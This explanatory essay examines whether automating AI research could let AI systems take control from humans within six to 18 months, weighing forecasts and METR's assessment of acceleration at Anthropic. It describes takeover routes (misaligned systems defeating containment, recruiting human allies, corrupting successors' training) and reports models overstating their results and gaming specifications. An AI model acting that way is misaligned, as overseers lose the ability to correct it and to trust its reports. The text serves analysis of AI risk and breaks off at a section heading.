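# The argument that automated AI research could end human control within six to 18 months

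## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, said that AI could take control away from humanity within six to 12 months. He was speaking in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026). He saw a reasonable chance that, on the current course, companies will build AI systems much better than people at almost everything within a year, and that people "would have very little chance of competing with them or controlling them". He put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

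His main short-term worry is how such systems might arrive. AI companies increasingly use AI to develop AI, and he argued that this could rapidly raise both the quantity and the quality of the labour that goes into each new system (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He thinks people would probably lose the ability to control what they were building somewhere in that process. Slowing down halfway would be painful, partly because the companies' security is too weak to stop a rival from stealing the systems or the methods behind them.

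Christiano had explained a week earlier what he means by a takeover, in public lectures in Toronto that Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and a private citizen or a president who tried to stop them would have about as much success as one person trying to stop the US military. He spoke of a high risk within three years and placed much of it after the first 12 months, so six to 12 months is the early part of the period he worries about.

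Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen and was not reporting the board's views, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

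An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models. Companies improve their models by adding compute or by improving the software, which here means the training methods, data and code. AI research here means designing, coding, running and interpreting the experiments that lead to better models. It is automated when AI systems do that work.

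Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI does much of the work of building the next. Many copies of one model help a company train a better one, and the company then puts copies of the better one to work, so no single machine has to rewrite its own code. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at almost every cognitive task. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems, whether or not they could later recover.

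### The six premises

Laid out step by step, the argument needs all of the following.

1. AI systems will soon do most or all AI research. Without this, AI remains a powerful tool in the hands of a few thousand researchers, and the field moves at roughly the speed at which those people can decide what to try and make sense of the results. Dangerous systems might still come, but with much more warning.

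2. Automation will speed up AI progress sharply, and the speed-up will compound. A single jump is not enough. Suppose automation doubles the pace once, and after that new ideas become harder to find as fast as the AI workforce grows. A wait of ten years then becomes a wait of five, which matters a great deal but is nothing like a wait of months.

3. The resulting systems will be able in general, and not only at AI research. Programming and mathematics suit current training methods because a computer can check the answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that strength at such tasks implies the other advances that self-improvement would need. If ability stays that narrow, the feedback either stalls or yields superb engineers with middling skill at politics, biology or running a factory. Such systems could do serious damage to computer networks.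 It is much less clear that they could overpower a government.

4. Some of these systems will not reliably do what people intend, and a few months will be too short to detect the fault or repair it. Should alignment prove easy, a fast explosion would deliver very able systems that follow instructions. The danger would then lie with whoever gives the instructions: Chan and colleagues list the erosion of checks on power, within and between states and companies, as a risk separate from loss of control.

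5. Misaligned systems could defeat attempts to contain them. Christiano suggested in his lectures that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Where containment holds, misbehaviour is an accident, perhaps a very bad one, after which people switch the system off and find out what went wrong.

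6. Developers and states will not stop in time. The other five premises could all be true and no catastrophe would follow if companies declined to build the systems, or built them slowly enough to check each one. Christiano fears the opposite, that "our brakes are not good enough", and he expects rivalry among companies and between countries to keep everyone moving.

The conclusion needs all six premises, so modest doubts about each add up. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends with about a 26% chance that all six are true. Assuming the earlier premises matters because they can make the later ones more plausible. Many people find it far-fetched that software could defeat every attempt to contain it, but this is easier to accept of a system that already outperforms the best experts at almost everything. A critic who judges each premise in isolation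 and multiplies the six probabilities will therefore get a figure that is too low.

Someone can also reject the argument's timeline and still think that people may one day lose control of AI. The timeline depends on the premises about automation and compounding, and on the clause about months in the premise on alignment. The AI researcher Ege Erdil is close to this position. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of an explosion by then above 50%. Both agree that the world needs a plan for it.

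### Three clocks

"Six to 18 months" can refer to at least three periods: the time until AI systems do AI research without needing people, the time from that point to superintelligence, and the time from superintelligence to a loss of control that nobody can reverse. People who use the phrase often switch between them. Counted from December 2026, the window runs from about June 2027 to June 2028, and whether a forecast falls inside it depends heavily on which period it measures.

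On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, forecast two milestones separately. The first, a "superhuman AI researcher", is reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. The second, "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which comes close to superintelligence as defined above. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that the first will probably arrive during 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that the second will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

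If the superhuman AI researcher arrives in December 2027, late in the year they name, a forecast that AI research would be automated in "six to 18 months" would be right if it had been made 12 months earlier. In the group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes one calendar year. Superintelligence would then arrive in December 2028, 24 months after the forecast and six months outside the window. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found measurable progress running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At those speeds, the same step would take 16 to 18 months and end in the first half of 2029.

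Fully automated coding is an easier milestone than fully automated research, so the true gap should be somewhat shorter than these sums imply. But it would have to shrink to six months to fit the window. The group's November forecast implies a gap about that short, because it gives a sizeable chance of both milestones falling within 2027.

Patel accepts much the same mechanism but expects a longer gap between automated AI research and superintelligence. Salvaggio quotes him as saying that AI matching the best human AI researchers is "a couple of months away", yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he dates superintelligence to 2030. The first date falls before the six-to-18-month window opens, and the second may fall two years after it closes.

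The time from superintelligence to irreversible loss of control is the hardest of the three to estimate, and it may not start when the other two end. Christiano expects humans to lose control during the explosion, which could be before any system is superintelligent. They might also lose it long afterwards, if the systems first need factories, money or allies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover, in which AI systems are clearly in charge. People could pass the point of no return without noticing. An uneventful June 2028 would not show whether humans had already lost control, so this form of the claim is much harder to score than a forecast about who does the research at an AI company.

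The odds, as well as the dates, depend on which event is being forecast. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and that it is unlikely, though realistic, that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. Christiano's six to 12 months covers all three stretches at once. This is a stronger claim than a forecast of automated research on the same date, so evidence for that forecast only partly supports Christiano's claim.

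### From 1965 to a matter of months

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Because Good defined his machine as better at everything, he did not have to show that skill at AI research spreads to other activities. The present argument needs that premise, because it starts from systems that are good at AI research in particular. Good also saw the problem of control. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often cut this condition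 from the quotation, as Barrat complained in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good's paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but by 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, in a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, but he was wrong. His reasoning gave no basis for a date, because it began from a machine that nobody knew how to make. Over the following decades, the argument remained that an intelligence explosion would follow if someone built such a machine. *AI 2027* added dates, with 2027 as its authors' single most likely year and their medians somewhat later. Forecasts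 have since moved both later and earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human software engineers had moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The argument reached a much wider audience in September 2026 through a paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that they also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. Some of these people can see how their companies use AI internally, which outsiders mostly cannot, but those companies also gain when the public believes their products are powerful. Chan and colleagues ask governments to require standard reports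 on how far companies have automated their research, so that others can check.

Chan and colleagues start from work that AI systems already do, whereas Good started from an imagined machine. Anthropic, for example, reported that in March 2026 AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with no more than broad direction from people, and that by August the share had reached 26%. In their argument, better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. A loop that runs through software alone could complete a cycle in months. They consider four frictions that could slow it: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take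 time, such as long training runs. They judge that the evidence, which is preliminary and sometimes mixed, suggests the loop could overcome them.

According to the argument, people could lose control because doing less of the research will give them fewer chances to spot problems and leave them with less of the expertise to fix them. Nobody yet knows how to rely on AI systems for oversight instead. A misaligned system might then corrupt the training of its successors or escape the environment meant to contain it.

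None of this is a forecast of six to 18 months. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They tentatively extrapolate that AI systems will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they estimate that progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. They also write that productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion in AI progress, though newer systems are probably getting close. Mid-2028 is at the far end of the six-to-18-month window, and that date is only for AI systems completing months-long projects.

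The shorter dates came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself accounted for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest reason for their new forecast. Christiano also cited it, along with hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. The change from years to months therefore depends heavily on a recent estimate about one company. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have shortened their forecasts earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months before METR confirmed it.

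## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and increasingly run the experiments. People still make most of the decisions about what to build and test, which take fewer hours but determine whether the rest of the work is worthwhile. How close the argument's first premise is to coming true therefore depends on which parts of the work one considers.

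A small project might start with a researcher who suspects that models would learn faster from their own mistakes than from worked examples, and decides to test this. She designs an experiment, choosing which model to train, what data to use and what to compare the results with. Someone then has to write the code, launch the training runs and watch them for faults. The results are usually messier than hoped, and she has to work out what they mean and decide whether to try the idea at a larger scale, change it or drop it.

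Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists over sixty AI research tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective, but the scale helps in reading the companies' figures, which depend heavily on the level at which a task counts as AI's work.

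### Writing code and running experiments

Coding is the most automated part of AI research. Before February 2025, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase. That month Anthropic released a coding agent, a system that can write, run and fix code by itself over many steps. By May 2026 Claude's share was over 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In a securities filing in October, the company put the share at over 90% for September.

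Claude can also run experiments well once someone has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible, with fixed checks to catch cheating or breakage. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In a less tidy case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

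AI systems perform very differently on tasks that sound alike. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

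The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share of research it does. A project might take a person ten days, four of them spent programming. If AI writes 90% of the code, and every line takes the same effort, AI does 3.6 of the ten days' work. The true figure may be lower, because the lines that people still write could be the harder ones.

The volume of code also grows when code becomes easier to produce. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building exploratory tools or fixing old faults. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Such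 work raises AI's share of the code without replacing any work that people were already doing. That share also leaves out the work of reading and approving code, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes human review as the new bottleneck at the company.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's broader measure is the share of all research and development work that Claude led. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to the company's September report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains how the measure works. To lead a task, Claude must complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is very close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time,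 and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

Claude may well overrate its own work. A constant bias would inflate the 26% but would not explain the growth from under 1%, so the trend is more reliable than the figure itself, unless newer versions of Claude overrate their work more. Claude's contribution could still have grown more gradually than the index suggests, because the index would jump if many tasks moved from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time. For the same reason, the other 74% does not measure what people did unaided, because Claude may have done much of that work under closer direction.

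In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

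The success rates the company published in November make the intern sound less dependable. Without human intervention, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. A system that sometimes finishes a three-day task fits the September description, but a researcher who delegates a day's work still has to plan for the agent to fail about two-thirds of the time. The improvement is hard to interpret because, as The Rundown AI points out, the mix of tasks changed. Researchers may have become better at guessing which tasks the agents can do.

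Researchers are handing a lot of work to AI agents. In October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times the earlier figure. The median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Running time measures how busy the agents are, but it is very weak evidence of what they achieve. The survey answer is better evidence of usefulness, though the trade was hypothetical, and people in the same interviews complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

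### Open-ended research under test

In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI can design and interpret experiments by giving a team of Claude agents a problem from AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

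Epoch AI set a harder test in October. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found, according to the summary by Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?: Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

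Both tests gave the agents a score to improve, so the score cannot explain why they did so well in Anthropic's test and so badly in Epoch AI's. Part of the reason is that Anthropic's agents were compared with two people who had a week, while Epoch AI's were compared with an idea good enough to publish, and researchers had presumably discarded many that weren't. A capable researcher with the same budget might often fail to match that idea too. Epoch AI's test is still directly relevant to the argument, because an intelligence explosion would need a steady supply of such ideas.

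Newer models may be getting better at supplying original ideas. In one informal contest, the goal is to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the existing training schedule, whereas Fable introduced ideas of its own. As the title indicates, Fable was also good at specification gaming, which means scoring well in ways that the rules did not intend.

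The most realistic test used expert review instead of a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's work. They had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the answer far better than an ordinary referee could.

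The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors rejected both papers outright, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The initial ideas were quite good, and close to the ones the human teams had pursued. But the agents discarded those ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never seriously changed course afterwards, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

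Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get their drafts reviewed by other AI systems. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and in dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents therefore had the relevant criticism, but they responded by adding caveats when they should have scrapped the plan and started again.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so one badly designed agent is unlikely to be the cause. Both models are now behind the best available, and the researchers plan to test newer ones on more papers.

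Agents do worst at the first step, choosing a research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent picked its own questions and turned five of them into finished papers. AI reviewers found the papers good enough, or nearly so, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. During development, the kind of research the agent produced varied with the one or two sentences that set its area, so a person who writes those sentences still does a good part of the choosing.

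### Why the standard yardstick is wearing out

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. METR first estimates how long each task in a large collection takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

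p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 12 hours therefore does not mean that a model can work reliably for 12 hours. It also says nothing about how long the model itself takes, which is often far less.

To estimate a model's time horizon, h, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and these are running out. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Soon afterwards, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the human times for many of the longest tasks are guesses rather than measurements. Cotra also notes that, of the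 collection's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. The estimate therefore depends on a handful of failures. Replacing the solved tasks takes a lot of human work, because someone has to spend a month on a month-long task before METR can confirm its length.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its test collection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's old collection could not have shown this progress clearly.

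In the update, METR also tested the models on work that depends on judgment, and they did much worse. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing good tests of models is an ordinary part of AI research, so the first result matters more here. It also shows that a time horizon of a working week implies little about tasks of the same length that a computer can't grade.

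### Is research taste the last missing skill?

Researchers call the ability to pick experiments that produce useful results "research taste". Anthropic uses the term more broadly, to include judging whether a problem is worth solving, whether to believe a result and when to give up on an approach. Taste is valuable because large experiments use scarce compute. It is hard to train because it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good, whereas checking that a program runs faster takes seconds. Researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, already thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

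AI systems' research taste does seem to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, compared their suggestions with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The results show newer models beating older ones at the same decisions, but they do not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had erred. OpenAI researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra.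 One of them had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

Anthropic argues that taste may matter less than people hope. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never acquires good taste, each researcher could steer far more work. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that steering stays a small job. If agents run ten times as many experiments, researchers have ten times as many results to interpret, and the trouble with code review suggests they may struggle to keep up.

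AI systems lack other skills besides taste. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored explicit length limits, lost track of instructions and had no sense of how much time was left. The models in Epoch AI's test exaggerated their results, which is a serious fault when those results guide the next experiment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two strongest then available, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee. Several of these faults look easier to train away than poor taste, because a computer can immediately check a page limit or a budget. Taste is probably the hardest of the missing skills, but an AI company would also need its systems to be dependable before it could do without human researchers.

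Experts disagree about what to conclude from this kind of evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes a workshop the policy research group held in July 2025. The participants could not agree whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off as companies automate more of their research. Participants with different views also made different assumptions about how AI research works, so CSET warns that new data on automation may not settle the disagreement.

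How people interpret Anthropic's 26% depends on what they think drives research progress. Someone who thinks research is mostly patient engineering will conclude that AI does a quarter of the job and that the rest will follow. Someone who thinks a few good ideas drive most progress will conclude that AI has taken over a quarter that matters little, and would be almost as unimpressed by 60%. A direct comparison of judgment would be more informative. A company could give equal compute to experiments chosen by AI and by its staff, then count which of them improved the next model. People who hold the first view should expect AI's choices to catch up soon, while those who hold the second should expect them to lag for years.

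Only the AI companies could run that comparison at full scale. They often use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders' tests may lag behind what the companies already have. CSET found that public evidence on automation depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release, and concluded that an intelligence explosion might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

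## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

Outsiders got their best look so far at this question in autumn 2026, after Anthropic gave METR access to its internal records. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

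METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than they used to, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. Figures on how much work AI does cannot answer these questions, because a company could hand 90% of its coding to AI and still improve its models at the old rate if coding had never limited its progress.

METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The conclusion covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a computer or a language model can grade. METR also had to trust Anthropic's records. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but it neither asked for nor received the chance to run them itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

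### How AECI works

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can track progress for only a short time, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. An index that combines many benchmarks lasts longer. Anthropic's covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. It relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. In a common form of the theory,

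p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where p is the score to expect from a model on a benchmark, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores at once, so a model can have a place on the scale without having taken every test.

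Analysts can check whether progress has sped up by plotting each model's ability against its release date, then fitting one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives the change in pace. If models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30, the ratio is 2x, and each year brings as much progress as two years did before.

The ratio of the two slopes depends on where the first line ends, as in the comparison Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. When the first line ended at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. When it ended one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rose by a factor of 4.28, because a single very good model then largely determined the second line.

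The size of a point also depends partly on how the analyst assumes task difficulty is distributed, because nobody can directly observe whether the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the step from 140 to 150. Assuming that the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty makes recent progress look faster.

### How firm is the doubling?

METR tried several versions of the analysis. Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, both report how much the result differed between versions.

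| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment from all the evidence | about 2x; anything from 1.3x to 3x would not surprise METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4x |

The main AECI result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa explains that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not uncertainty about which models belong in the fit. Changing the assumption about task difficulty produces a range of 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Every version METR tried shows some speed-up, but AECI alone is not enough to determine whether it is slight or close to a tripling.

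METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4x. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' abilities, in which case part of the doubling was not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that the rivals' scores distort the comparison. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

METR settled on "about twice" because it had evidence besides AECI, much of it confidential. Most of the team agreed, but not everyone did.

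The estimate of AI's contribution is even less certain. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times faster. One way to get that figure is to assume that the causes of the speed-up multiply, so that AI's share of a 2x overall pace is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74x. The same calculation gives 1.2x if the overall pace is really 1.3x, and 2.4x if it is really 3x.

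METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute was not a cause, since the growth had not sped up. It thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025 and that AI had become the main factor by the following October. In interviews, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

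In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is compatible with a doubling of the overall pace of research, since research also needs compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that such a doubling would require making researchers' labour roughly ten times as productive. But people are bad at judging how long their work would have taken without help, and a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still learn nothing from them.

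METR found that AI was mostly helping people do research faster. AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon. Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR on both points in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

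### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information.

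According to Bot Mutiny, METR lists material it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A sceptic would most want to check these. An estimate of algorithmic progress would show directly whether Anthropic was finding better training methods faster, whereas benchmark scores show this only indirectly. The details of bottlenecks would help readers judge whether the pace can keep rising. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see how it reached that view.

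Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as a hint that the confidential case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Someone who fears an intelligence explosion has a reason to accept that defence, because publishing the methods might bring the explosion closer. A government could check the work without publishing the methods by reading the full report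 in private, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it.

There is good public evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores began rising faster in late 2025, but weaker evidence for the figure of 2x. Readers have to rely largely on METR's judgment for the claim that AI caused most of the increase, and METR itself said this reliance is much greater than would be ideal.

METR's record gives some reason to trust that judgment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was weak evidence. Mowshowitz also says that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its expectations.

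There are also reasons for caution. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

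### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

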